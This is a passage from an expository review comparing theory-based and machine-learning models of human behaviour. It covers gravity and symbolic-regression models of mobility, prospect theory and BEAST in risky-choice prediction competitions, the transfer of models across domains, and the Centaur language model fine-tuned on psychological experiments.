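A second search supports the general pattern but not the details. *Distilling human mobility models with symbolic regression* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a different program on seven datasets from China, England and the United States. Among five-symbol formulas, a gravity model in which flows decline exponentially with distance was the most accurate on six datasets and only 1.6% less accurate than the best on the seventh. Longer formulas differed between datasets and were hard to explain. When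 Guo and colleagues ran the Bayesian machine scientist on the English and American data, it tended to produce formulas with more than 20 symbols.

The two teams also got different results on how flows decline with distance. Exponential decline beat a power of distance on all seven of Guo and colleagues' datasets, but did worse on CPC in five of the six states in the other study. The error measure may be part of the reason, because Guo and colleagues minimised squared error in the flows themselves, which gives the largest flows much more influence. Theory allows either form, since a standard derivation yields exponential decline if the cost of travel is proportional to distance, and a power of distance if the cost is proportional to its logarithm.

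Guo and colleagues also tested whether a search can recover a known formula from artificial flows, which they generated from three models with added noise. With about as much noise as in real data, the search usually recovered the two gravity models. It was less reliable for the radiation model, which replaces distance with the number of people who live closer to the origin than the destination does. The search returned the wrong formula for 25 datasets generated by the radiation model, and in 24 of those the wrong formula fitted better than the right one. The formula that best fits real travel data could therefore also be wrong.

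### New states and newer models

Cabanas-Tirapu and colleagues refitted the parameters of two formulas for six states outside the original data, and the formulas were as accurate there as in the first six. They were also significantly better than random forests on three of the four measures. The forests had not been retrained on the new states, which gave the refitted formulas an advantage, but the formulas with their original parameters also outperformed the forests.

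Later work has mostly compared plain gravity models with more flexible ones. Wang (2025), in *AMBIT*, predicted hourly taxi trips between zones of New York City. The best gravity model had a CPC of 0.70, and an ensemble of decision trees reached 0.78. Wang suggests that simple gravity models predict taxi trips less accurately because demand varies with the hour and the neighbourhood.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Human Mobility Network Reconstruction with neuroGravity*, point out that Deep Gravity can't be used in a city with no travel data, because it needs the number of departures from each place. They modified it so that it no longer needed this number, and gave it the flows among a tenth of each city's areas. The modified network did well in some cities but failed in Porto and Bogotá. Their own model, neuroGravity, first uses a separate classifier to predict which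 pairs of areas have any trips, and combines a gravity formula with a network. In Boston its CPC was 0.73, against 0.63 for plain gravity.

Results from newer deep networks don't settle the question either. *Do Satellites See Commuters?* (2026) gives a CPC of about 0.59 for WeDAN, a network that generates all the flows in an area together, on a benchmark of 3,233 American areas. Guo and colleagues' exponential gravity model scored 0.73 on commuting between American counties, but the tasks differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the models.

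## How much does psychological theory add to predictions of risky choices?

The gravity model does not explain why people travel. Theories of how people choose between gambles are much more detailed, so risky choice is a better place to measure how much a theory adds to a prediction. Researchers can also describe each choice problem completely with a few numbers and give the same problem to many people.

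Suppose a volunteer can either take 6 shekels for certain or accept a gamble that pays 50 shekels with probability 0.4 and loses 20 with probability 0.6. The gamble's expected value, which is its average payoff over many plays, is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 20, or 8 shekels. A volunteer who cared only about expected value would accept the gamble.

### Two theories of the same choice

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, assumes that people replace each payoff and each probability with a subjective one. For this gamble,

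value = w(0.4) × u(50) + w(0.6) × u(−20)

A gain of *x* counts as *x*^α and a loss of *x* as −λ × *x*^α. If α is below 1, each extra shekel matters less than the one before, and if λ is above 1, losses matter more than gains. The weight on a probability *p* is

w(*p*) = δ*p*^γ / (δ*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)

In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) fitted this version to experimental choices and obtained α = 0.91, λ = 1.14, γ = 0.84 and δ = 0.83. With these values, the win counts as 35.2 with a weight of 0.37, and the loss as −17.4 with a weight of 0.54. The gamble is therefore worth 3.7, compared with 5.1 for the certain 6 shekels. A softmax function converts this difference into a 41% chance that the volunteer gambles.

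BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools), which Ido Erev, Ori Plonsky and others published in 2017, assumes that people estimate each option's expected value and also imagine a few outcomes:

value = estimate of expected value + average of a small mental sample + noise

BEAST draws the imagined outcomes with four sampling tools:

- **Unbiased** draws follow the stated probabilities, so the loss comes up 60% of the time.
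- **Equal weighting** treats all the outcomes as equally likely, so the loss comes up half the time.
- **Sign** registers only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss. The certain option is always a gain, and the gamble is a gain 40% of the time.
- **Pessimism** favours the worst outcome, here the loss of 20.

Suppose the volunteer makes three unbiased draws and imagines two losses and one win. The sample averages 3.3, so the gamble is worth 8 + 3.3 = 11.3, less than the certain option's 6 + 6 = 12. The gamble is worth more only if at least two of the draws are wins, so, ignoring noise, about 65% of volunteers who sample this way would refuse it.

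Both theories predict that most people will refuse the gamble, but for different reasons. In prospect theory, the subjective values and weights make the gamble unattractive. In BEAST, people refuse mainly because the gamble usually pays less than the certain option, and a small sample tends to reflect what usually happens. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) explain in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* that prospect theory assumes people believe the stated probabilities and value each option separately. BEAST assumes they doubt the description and use it as a reminder of similar past experiences.

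### The 2018 competition

Plonsky, Erev and three colleagues held a competition to find which models best predict risky choices. The data came from 926 volunteers, who made 694,500 choices in 270 problems. Volunteers faced each of their problems 25 times. They got no feedback on the first five choices, then saw the payoffs of both options after each later one. Contestants received the results for 210 problems. For the other 60, they had to predict the share of volunteers who would choose a given option in each block of five trials. They submitted their code before the organisers published the test problems, so nobody could tune a model to those problems. Twenty entries arrived in time.

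The organisers expressed accuracy as an equivalent number of observations, the number of volunteers whose average choice would predict the next volunteer's as well as the model does. If choices vary between people with variance *V*, the average of *n* people estimates the true choice rate with a mean squared error of *V*/*n*, so a model with a mean squared error of *M* predicts as well as the average of *V*/*M* people. If *V* is 0.12 and *M* is 0.006, the model is equivalent to 20 observations, and halving *M* would double that number.

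The table also gives the typical error in percentage points, which is the square root of the mean squared error.

| Model | Equivalent number of observations | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Winner: decision trees given BEAST's prediction and components | 23.7 | 7.5 |
| Best purely behavioural entry, a modified BEAST | 22.7 | 7.7 |
| The organisers' updated BEAST | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| Only entry without behavioural theory, ranked 16th | 15.2 | about 9.1 |

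The winner used gradient boosting to build 978 small decision trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it. Its inputs were the numbers that define the problem, BEAST's prediction, and 16 features that the designers of an earlier model had worked out by hand, such as how often one option pays more than the other.

The winner's lead over the best behavioural entry could easily be due to the choice of test problems, but its lead over the theory-free entry was statistically significant. The entries ranked second to fifth were all modified versions of BEAST and used no machine learning. With 210 problems to learn from, a good theory improved predictions more than a flexible algorithm did.

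However, a single theory-free entry is weak evidence about what such models could achieve. BEAST also had an advantage, because 150 of the training problems came from a 2015 competition in which it had already predicted well, and three of its creators were among the organisers.

Prospect theory has no account of learning from feedback, so Plonsky and colleagues also compared the theories on the first five trials alone. BEAST scored 15.2 on these, against 7.2 for prospect theory. When the researchers gave each theory's predictions to a random forest along with a description of the problem, the scores rose slightly, to 16.8 and 7.6. The learning algorithm didn't make up for the weaker theory. (The comparison slightly favours BEAST, whose parameters the researchers had fitted to more of the data.)

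Erev and colleagues conclude that the competitions challenge prospect theory's assumptions. They note that the theory has kept growing in popularity anyway, and they doubt how much people can learn from understanding a theory that predicts badly.

Neither theory helped much in the competition's other track, where contestants predicted the choices of 30 individual volunteers. Each target problem already had data from at least 90 other people, and none of the 12 entries beat simply predicting that each volunteer would do what the average person did. As with the collective table for movement, predictions based on other people's behaviour in the same situation were hard to improve on, but theory is more useful for problems nobody has faced yet.

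### Which part of a theory should a learner receive?

Plonsky and colleagues recommend giving a learning algorithm both a theory's overall prediction and the theory's separate mechanisms. They tested this on two-player games, using 120 for training and 120 for testing. The theory for these games assumes that players follow one of several strategies, such as maximising the joint payoff or minimising the difference between the players' payoffs. Every random forest in the table also received the games' payoffs.

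| Model | Mean squared error × 1,000, first player | Second player |
|---|---|---|
| Theory alone | 8.53 | 4.15 |
| Forest with the theory's prediction | 9.85 | 7.35 |
| Forest with the separate strategies | 7.68 | 4.62 |
| Forest with both | 6.93 | 4.00 |

The combination was the most accurate of the four for both players, which supports the recipe. But a forest with only the theory's prediction added did worse than the theory by itself, probably because 120 games were too few for it to learn when to depart from the theory. This contradicts Plonsky and colleagues' claim, based on the gambles, that adding a theory's prediction to a learner is always a good idea. The separate strategies contributed more than the theory's own way of combining them.

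### What changed with 13,000 problems

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues, who built the winning entry, then tested whether theory would still matter with far more data. For *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021), they collected choices online for about 13,000 problems (the choices13k dataset) and analysed 9,831 of them. They trained a series of neural networks, each with fewer constraints on what it could learn than the last.

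The most constrained network had to multiply each payoff's subjective value by its stated probability, as expected utility theory does, but could learn any curve for the subjective values. The second could also learn a curve for the probabilities, as in prospect theory. The third could value a gamble in any way that didn't depend on the alternative. The fourth received both gambles and had no constraints.

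| Network | Share of problems in which it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories (described below) | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained | 84.8% |

Letting the value of a gamble depend on the other option improved predictions the most. This is evidence against prospect theory's assumption that people value each option separately.

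The percentages understate the improvement, because a model that gives an option a 55% chance still counts as correct when 90% of people choose it. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror (2026) retrained several of these models and found a mean squared error of 0.0222 for the expected utility network and 0.0114 for the mixture of theories, so relaxing the constraints roughly halved the error.

Theory succeeded in the 2018 competition partly because the training set was small. The expected utility network overtook every hand-written version of expected utility theory after training on about a quarter of the data, or about 2,250 problems. The prospect theory network needed about a fifth of the data to do the same for its theory. When trained on only as many problems as earlier experiments had, all the networks were less accurate than BEAST, but the unconstrained network overtook BEAST as the data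 grew.

Theory remained useful in a hybrid model called the mixture of theories. The model contains two curves for payoffs and two for probabilities, and two small networks determine how they are blended for each problem. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed choice rate. It predicted choices on new problems as accurately as the unconstrained network and needed less data to do so.

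The learned curves are easy to read. One payoff curve treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One probability curve is a straight line, and the other exaggerates small probabilities, much as Kahneman and Tversky proposed. Prospect theory's curves still describe choices well if the model can change them according to the alternative, so the competitions don't refute the theory as a whole. But the mixture is only partly interpretable, because the networks that choose the blend are opaque.

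### Does theory still help when data are plentiful?

In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the journal version of the competition paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) tested the winning design, now called BEAST-GB, on two large datasets. It predicted choices more accurately than both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. They conclude that theory can improve predictions even when data are plentiful and the theory does badly by itself, whereas Peterson and colleagues' results might suggest that a learner with enough data needs no theory beyond a few constraints.

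Results from another team are consistent with this. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) compared several models on choices13k. BEAST, with parameters from laboratory data, had a mean squared error of 0.0253. Two networks given only the description of each problem had errors of 0.0130 and 0.0133. A random forest and a support vector machine, which were also given features like those in the winning entry, had errors of 0.0103 and 0.0100. BEAST predicted these choices poorly, but features based on its mechanisms seem to have improved the predictions of the last two models.

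Not all of that gain is due to psychology. The features include the difference between the gambles' expected values, which anyone could calculate without a theory of behaviour. The comparison also has no forest or support vector machine without the features, so part of the gain may come from the choice of algorithm. (How these models do on data from a different experiment is a matter for the next section.)

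Readable models also predict these data well. Seror's random rule model contains twelve fixed rules, similar to the eight described earlier, each of which selects one of the gambles or neither. A softmax function weights the rules according to twelve features of the problem. If the rules that select the left gamble have 70% of the weight of all the rules that select a gamble, the model predicts that 70% of people will choose the left one. The model's error was 0.0117, almost as low as the 0.0114 of the mixture of theories.

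The rules' names may be misleading, however. About half the weight goes to two rules that always take the left or always the right gamble, which Seror interprets as inattention, but the weights themselves depend on the difference in expected value, among other features. With only those two rules, the model would be an ordinary logistic regression on the twelve features, and a high weight on "take the left gamble" could just mean that the left gamble is better. Seror reports that the division of weight among the rules is stable in several checks, including one that removes these two.

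*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) applies symbolic regression, the search for formulas described in the previous section, to the gambles in choices13k. The search produced two known theories, expected utility and prospect theory, and one of its versions of prospect theory predicted the majority's choice in 82.4% of problems. Peterson and colleagues' prospect theory network achieved 82.3%, so within this theory a network has little advantage over a written formula. The larger gains came from dropping the theory's assumption that people value each gamble separately.

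### Does BEAST explain the winning model?

Plonsky and colleagues argued in 2019 that people can understand the winner's predictions, even though its 978 trees are hard to follow. The predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's. The researchers inferred that in almost every case the winner's predictions depend mainly on expected values and on the probability of regret, meaning the chance that the other option will pay more.

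Any two accurate models will largely agree, though, because both are close to the truth. Suppose the true choice rates have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across problems. Two models with typical errors like the winner's and BEAST's would then correlate at about 0.9 even if their errors were unrelated. The correlation of 0.963 is higher, as expected when one model is an input to the other, but accuracy alone could account for most of it.

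The remaining disagreement isn't small either. With the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.963 could mean that the two sets of predictions differ by about 7 points on every problem, which is nearly as large as the winner's error. It could equally mean that they agree perfectly on 54 of the 60 test problems and differ by 22 points on the other six. Correlation also ignores differences of scale. If BEAST predicted rates of 20%, 50% and 80% for three problems and the winner predicted 35%, 50% and 65%, the correlation would still be 1.

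Any advantage the winner has over BEAST must come from the cases where their predictions differ, and BEAST can't explain those. Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies here, because a user who sees only BEAST's reasons doesn't know when they fail. The trees may have found real patterns that BEAST lacks in some of these cases and fitted noise in others. Examining the largest disagreements and checking them against new data would help to separate the real patterns from the noise. According to the 2025 article, BEAST-GB helped its designers improve BEAST, so at least some of the disagreement was probably informative.

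Even complete agreement with BEAST would explain only the model, not how the volunteers chose. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror used the competition data to test whether BEAST reproduces how closely each person's choices fit a few simple rules. For 52.9% of the volunteers, the real choices fitted a few rules significantly better than BEAST's simulated choices did. BEAST can therefore predict the average choice rate well and still miss something about how individuals decide.

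### Gambles described in words

Outside the laboratory, people seldom see exact probabilities. Marantz and Plonsky (2025), in *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, studied 1,000 choices between options that a language model had described without numbers. In one, the first option pays 1 for certain, and the second pays 5 with probability 0.23 and 2 otherwise. The second always pays more, so nobody who sees the numbers has a reason to choose the first. The model described the first as consistent but without surprisingly high rewards, and the second as suited to people who enjoy the chance of a larger gain. Someone who reads only these descriptions could reasonably choose either.

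About 31 people made each choice. The researchers trained their models on 900 of the problems and tested them on the other 100.

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, trained on these choices and on numerical gambles | 0.0110 |
| GPT-4o, trained on these choices only | 0.0121 |
| Small network using numerical summaries of the text | 0.0138 |
| Language model playing the part of volunteers | 0.0170 |
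| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Decision trees using only features based on BEAST | 0.0395 |

For gambles described in text, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, which used no behavioural theory, was the most accurate, and the model that relied most on BEAST was the least accurate. The order was reversed for gambles described with numbers. On 104 test problems from choices13k, BEAST-GB had an error of 0.0094, compared with 0.0104 for a GPT-4o trained on the same data. Both predicted the majority's choice 89% of the time. With so few test problems, this difference in error could be due to chance, but the BEAST features did too poorly on text for chance to explain the result.

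This result may reflect how the researchers applied the theory rather than the theory itself. BEAST needs payoffs and probabilities, which the descriptions leave out. Marantz and Plonsky therefore asked a language model to judge, for example, which option had the better worst case, and gave the trees only these judgements. The trees had no information about the descriptions' tone or emphasis, which may have influenced the volunteers. But the winner of the 2018 competition received the full problem as well as the theory. A comparable test for text would give a model both the descriptions and the features based on BEAST.

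## Which models hold up with new people and new problems?

GPT-4o was more accurate than the models based on BEAST when volunteers read descriptions in words, but not when they saw numbers. Anyone using a model in a new setting needs to know how much its accuracy is likely to change. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) estimate this in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* by fitting each model in one setting, which they call a domain, and testing it in many others.

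### Three measures of transfer

Suppose volunteers in Zurich and Beijing each say what sure amount they would find as good as a particular gamble. A researcher fits prospect theory to the Zurich answers and uses it to predict the Beijing answers, with a typical error of $6. The error would have been $5 if the researcher had fitted prospect theory to the Beijing answers, and $4 if they had fitted the best competing model to them.

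- **Transfer error** is the error in the new domain, here $6.
- **Normalised transfer error** divides this by the lowest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to the new domain, which gives 6/4, or 1.5. It allows for the fact that some groups' answers are harder to predict than others'.
- **Transfer deterioration** divides the transfer error by the same model's error when fitted to the new domain, which gives 6/5, or 1.2. It measures how much the researcher would gain by refitting the model in Beijing. A model that is equally bad everywhere has a deterioration of 1, so a low value doesn't mean that the model is accurate.

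One pair of cities could be unusual, so Andrews and colleagues calculate each measure for every pair of domains. With 44 domains, there are 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways to fit a model in one and test it in another. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the results is a forecast interval for a domain that nobody has studied yet. If the new domain is a random draw from the same source as the others, the probability that its result falls within the range is at least

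2 × 0.95 × (44 − 1)/(44 + 1) − 1 = 0.816

This is less than 90% because the 1,892 pairs don't include the new domain.

The planner's metro station doesn't meet the condition, because the months after it opens are not a random draw from the same source as the months before. Andrews and colleagues point out that the method could still work for such forecasts, but only with many pairs of records from before and after similar changes elsewhere.

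### Putting a price on a gamble

The researchers applied these measures to 44 groups of volunteers, or subject pools, from 14 papers in experimental economics. They compared two theories with two flexible algorithms. The theories were expected utility, which has one adjustable parameter, and prospect theory, which has four. The algorithms were a random forest and kernel regression. The researchers call both algorithms black boxes, but neither is a deep network, so the results are only indirect evidence about deep networks.

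When the training and test answers came from the same pool, each algorithm was slightly more accurate than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. The table gives the average error within a pool relative to the forest's, then the forecast intervals for a model fitted to one pool and tested on another.

| Model | Error within a pool | Transfer error | Normalised error | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
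| Expected utility | 1.21 | $2.56 to $16.41 | 1.04 to 2.14 | 1.00 to 1.30 |
| Prospect theory | 1.06 | $2.46 to $15.99 | 1.02 to 2.62 | 1.00 to 1.82 |
| Random forest | 1 | $2.71 to $31.39 | 1.02 to 6.42 | 1.02 to 6.42 |
| Kernel regression | about 1 | $2.75 to $33.62 | 1.02 to 5.33 | 1.01 to 5.29 |

The intervals have similar lower limits, but the algorithms' upper limits are much higher. The forest's transfer error was lower than prospect theory's in about 35% of the pairs, though rarely by much, and in the worst case it was about 33 times as high. Prospect theory's main advantage is therefore that it avoids occasional very large errors. Expected utility was the least accurate model within pools but had the lowest upper limit for normalised error.

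Thirty of the pools came from one international study, so they may not be independent. When Andrews and colleagues treated each of the 14 papers as one domain, the algorithms still transferred worse than the theories.

### New people or new gambles?

The algorithms transferred worse than the theories when the gambles changed, but not detectably worse when only the people changed. In the international study, volunteers in 29 countries answered the same 27 gambles, and those in the thirtieth answered 23 of them. A model that moved from one country to another therefore faced new people but familiar gambles, and the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable between the theories and the algorithms. This is evidence against the explanation that flexible algorithms transfer badly because they learn the peculiarities of the people in their training data.

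Andrews and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small example. In the training data, people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on this one gamble predicts $3 for everything. Expected utility theory can also fit the answer exactly, by raising payoffs to the power 0.58. If a second group values the same gamble at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But suppose the new gamble pays $20 with probability 0.1 and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The tree still predicts $3, while the theory predicts about $10.90. (The paper's own parameter would put the first gamble at $1.46 instead of $3, but its prediction for the second is almost the same, at $10.80.)

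A random forest averages the answers in its training data, so it can't predict a sum larger than any in that data. Kernel regression predicts from the similarity between a new gamble and the training gambles. With the settings in the paper, two gambles whose larger prizes differ by $5 have a similarity of exp(−25/3), or about 0.0002. The method therefore predicts almost $0 for a gamble unlike any in its training data, unless someone rescales the prizes first.

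The researchers also tried to predict the ratio of the forest's error to prospect theory's, using the gambles but not people's answers. A second random forest reduced the mean squared error of this prediction from 2.57 to 0.76. Most of the improvement came from information about the training gambles, and information about the test gambles alone hardly helped.

In three pools, every gamble had the same two prizes. When the forest was trained on one of these pools, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other pools. These three pools supplied the training data in 129 of the 1,892 pairs, or 7%, which is more than the 5% of pairs above the upper limit of the forecast interval. The forest's upper limit of 6.42 therefore probably depends heavily on these pools, which nobody would choose for training a flexible algorithm. When Andrews and colleagues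 trained on three pools at a time, the forest's interval was much narrower, but prospect theory still transferred better.

### From the laboratory to the internet

Thomas and colleagues ran a similar test with deep networks. They used laboratory choices by student volunteers in Israel, taken from the 2015 competition, and the choices13k data, which Peterson and colleagues collected from online workers in the United States. The two datasets use the same problem format but share few problems. The laboratory dataset was too small to train a network from scratch, so the researchers first trained one on BEAST's predictions for many artificial problems.

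The table gives typical errors on held-back problems, in percentage points.

| Training data | Model | Laboratory problems | Online problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | BEAST | 9.9 | 15.9 |
| Laboratory | Random forest with psychological features | 10.5 | 13.3 |
| Laboratory | Network, first trained on BEAST's predictions | 7.3 | 16.6 |
| Online | Random forest with psychological features | 12.0 | 10.1 |
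| Online | Network, first trained on BEAST's predictions | 11.7 | 10.0 |
| Online | The same network without BEAST | 13.9 | 11.4 |

Every model was less accurate on data it had not trained on. The network trained on laboratory data had the lowest error in the table on the laboratory problems but the highest on the online problems. Basing a model on theory did little to prevent this, since BEAST did almost as badly on the online problems. A large dataset didn't help either, because a network trained on thousands of online problems predicted the laboratory choices less accurately than BEAST did.

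Thomas and colleagues call this dataset bias, meaning that the data reflect how and where the researchers collected them. To find the cause, they trained a network on each dataset and compared the networks' predictions for the same problems. The network trained on online data made predictions closer to 50%, especially when one gamble was clearly better. A gamble is most clearly better when it dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely to pay any given amount or more, and more likely for some amounts. For 95% of such problems, people chose the better gamble 84% to 100% of the time in the laboratory and 62% to 97% of the time online.

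The researchers found this pattern by testing features from earlier research on choice. SHAP, a popular method for explaining a network's predictions, did not reveal it in any straightforward way.

They then tested whether online workers behave like the laboratory volunteers but with more random error. Their model assumes that 27.6% of the workers guess. For the rest, it multiplies the log-odds of the laboratory network's prediction by 0.62, which moves the prediction towards 50%. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose an option, this scaling lowers the prediction to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%.

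This adjustment reduced the laboratory network's typical error on the online problems from 16.6 to 12.4 points, close to the 11.4 of the network trained only on online data. But the researchers estimated the adjustment's two numbers from online choices, and they did not adjust the other laboratory models this way. BEAST might have improved as much if they had.

Random error also describes the behaviour without fully explaining it. The online workers had less practice with each problem and earned less, so they may have learned less or paid less attention. The data contain only the share of people who chose each option, so a quarter of the workers guessing all the time would look the same as everyone guessing a quarter of the time.

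The bias affects readable models too. When one gamble dominates, the mixture of theories uses a fixed choice rate. That rate comes from the online workers, so it may be wrong for other people. Peterson and colleagues tested their models on data from a different recruitment service, but that service was also online.

### A city with no local records

Applying a model of movement to another city is a greater change, because all the places are new. *Relative Transitions, Not Absolute Destinations* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could generate realistic days of check-ins for a city from a map of its places and their categories, without any record of local movements. The study used Foursquare data from ten cities in 14 combinations, such as training on New York and generating trips in Tokyo.

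Three of the models were simple: a Markov model of transitions between categories (such as office to restaurant), a gravity model with distance exponents fitted elsewhere, and DITRAS, which combines a diary of activities with a gravity rule for choosing places. The researchers also adapted three neural models, MIRAGE, GTG and COLA. The adaptation may have put these models at a disadvantage, because they were not designed for cities without local data.

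Four measures compare the generated trips with real ones, for instance in length or in where they start and end. The other four measure how useful the generated trips are for training prediction and recommendation systems. The researchers compare the scores of systems trained on generated trips with those of the same systems trained on real trips.

As with travel flows, which of these six models is best depends on the measure. A simple model was the most realistic in 42 of 56 comparisons, while a neural model was the most useful in 41 of 56. A model with a gravity rule reproduced where trips start and end better than the other five in all 14 transfers.

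The team's own model, Nomad, did better overall than any of the six. It learns kinds of move instead of destinations, so it doesn't depend on the places in any one city. It represents each move by the change in the type of place, the displacement on the map and the time that passes, and then finds places in the new city that match. A small network also determines at each step whether the person returns to an earlier place or explores a new one, much as in the exploration and preferential return model.

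Nomad's error was about 15% lower for realism and 3% lower for usefulness than that of the best of its six rivals on each measure. The 3% margin is small given how much the scores vary between runs. Nomad also lost on average in 3 of the 14 transfers. In the transfer from Osaka to Fukuoka, its error for where trips start and end was 0.54, compared with 0.21 for DITRAS.

The decision to return matters most for individual sequences. When Wang and colleagues removed it in the transfer from New York to Tokyo, the generated trips remained about as realistic overall, but the average gap between prediction systems trained on generated trips and those trained on real ones grew from 32% to 43%. Training on more cities hardly helped. In most tests, adding a small fraction of the new city's trips brought the errors close to those of a model with full local data.

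### When built-in structure helps

Structure helps most when the new problem lies outside the range of the training data and the structure is still true there. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes many economic theories as having hidden quantities, such as how much a prize is worth to someone, and a rule that turns them into an outcome. In the example with prizes of $10 and $20, the rule determines nearly all of the prediction. Expected utility theory values the new gamble at between $10 and $11, whatever degree of risk aversion the researcher estimates from the first one. The theory can therefore rule out an answer of $3 even if it isn't exactly right about people.

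When the people change but the problems stay similar, the rule does much less to keep predictions accurate, because the fitted parameters may be wrong for the new group. The obvious remedy is to refit the model, which takes little new data if it has few parameters.

A model built on a wrong assumption can predict worse than a flexible one. BEAST assumes that people make fewer random errors when one gamble dominates the other. This assumption fit the laboratory volunteers better than the online workers and probably contributed to BEAST's large errors online, though Thomas and colleagues didn't test this separately. Similarly, the exponent in the travel formula led it to predict far too many trips to one large city in California. A random forest can't extrapolate beyond the range of its training data, which makes it less accurate when the prizes in gambles grow but helped prevent such an extreme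 error in California.

One compromise is to start with a theory and let data override it. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a network that learns first from artificial data generated by an economic model and then from real data. It priced financial options much more accurately than either the economic model or a network trained only on real data, even though the economic model may be wrong. Thomas and colleagues trained their network in the same way, starting with BEAST's predictions. Its typical error on laboratory problems was 11.7 points, compared with 13.9 for the same network without BEAST. But some of that gain may not come from psychological theory, because BEAST's parameters came from laboratory data and so gave the network indirect information about how those volunteers chose.

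## Has a language model trained on experiments learned the tasks or shortcuts?

Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur in 2025. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights, which had learned from ordinary text rather than from a theory's predictions. They then fine-tuned it, or trained it further on narrower material, using the records of 160 psychological experiments.

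They wrote out each volunteer's session as a transcript, with the instructions, every problem and keypress, and any feedback. In one experiment, volunteers learn which trees grow well in which of two gardens. A typical entry describes a leafy tree with few branches in the north garden, followed by the key the volunteer pressed to reject it, J, and the 50 points that planting it would have earned. The collection, Psych-101, contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 volunteers, mostly in experiments on learning and decision-making.

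Fine-tuning left Llama's own weights unchanged and added small sets of new ones, called adapters. Where a layer used to multiply its input *X* by a table of weights *W*, the output became

*Y* = *XW* + α × *X* *L*₁ *L*₂

Training adjusts only *L*₁ and *L*₂, and α scales their contribution. If a layer turns 8,000 numbers into 8,000 others, *W* has 64 million entries. Centaur's adapters reduce the input to 8 numbers, so *L*₁ and *L*₂ would have 64,000 entries each. Across the whole model, there are 0.15% as many new weights as old ones. Training raised the probability that the model assigned to the keys volunteers pressed, without scoring its predictions of the rest of the transcript.

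Centaur can use everything earlier in the transcript to predict a choice, including the volunteer's previous choices. Much of the dispute about the model is about how much it relies on those previous choices.

### New volunteers and altered tasks

The table gives negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
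| New volunteers in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Choice between three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Centaur predicted new volunteers' choices better than the specialised models in all but one of the experiments for which the team had such a model. But the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit a model to each person, whereas Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all the training volunteers, so a fast learner and a slow one had the same learning rate. Centaur could adapt to each volunteer by reading their earlier choices. So could Llama, which predicted almost as well as the specialised models without any fine-tuning.

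The specialised model did especially badly with three slot machines. Its score of 0.98 is not much better than the 1.10 (ln 3) expected from guessing. The model's parameters came from a single experiment with two machines, while Centaur was trained on Psych-101, which also includes experiments with more than three. The new problem therefore fell within the range Centaur had seen, so this result need not contradict the finding that theories of risky choice transfer better than flexible algorithms.

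Fine-tuning also helped with logical reasoning, which Psych-101 doesn't cover, but the typical probability the model assigned to the volunteer's actual response rose only from 15% to 19%.

### Prediction without a theory

An early criticism came from the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They welcome Psych-101 as a resource but object that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition. They also argue that even a model that behaved like a person in every test might teach us nothing about why people behave as they do.

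In their simple tests of the first point, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven, and it could be made to give a reaction time of 1 millisecond (O'Grady, 2025, *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind*). Centaur can recall so many digits because they remain in the text it is reading, and nothing in its design makes them fade. A mechanistic model of memory would include a limit, so it would predict failure on a long list even if nobody had tested one.

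The reaction-time test is weaker evidence, since the model presumably produced the number as it would any other text. Binz and colleagues had used a better measure, the spread of Centaur's probabilities. People tend to respond more slowly when several responses are plausible, and this spread tracked their response times more closely than the spread of the cognitive models' probabilities did. Centaur can therefore reflect a pattern in human response times without having any limit on its own speed.

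Bowers questions whether Centaur explains behaviour, comparing it to a digital clock, which can agree with an analogue one while working quite differently inside. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) similarly argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because the same method could fit data from any source, human or not. Binz and colleagues did test whether the trained model is specific to people. In a game where volunteers guess what another player will do, Centaur predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy and an artificial player's with 35%, much as volunteers had. But this tests only the model trained on human data, so it doesn't show whether the same method could fit data from other sources.

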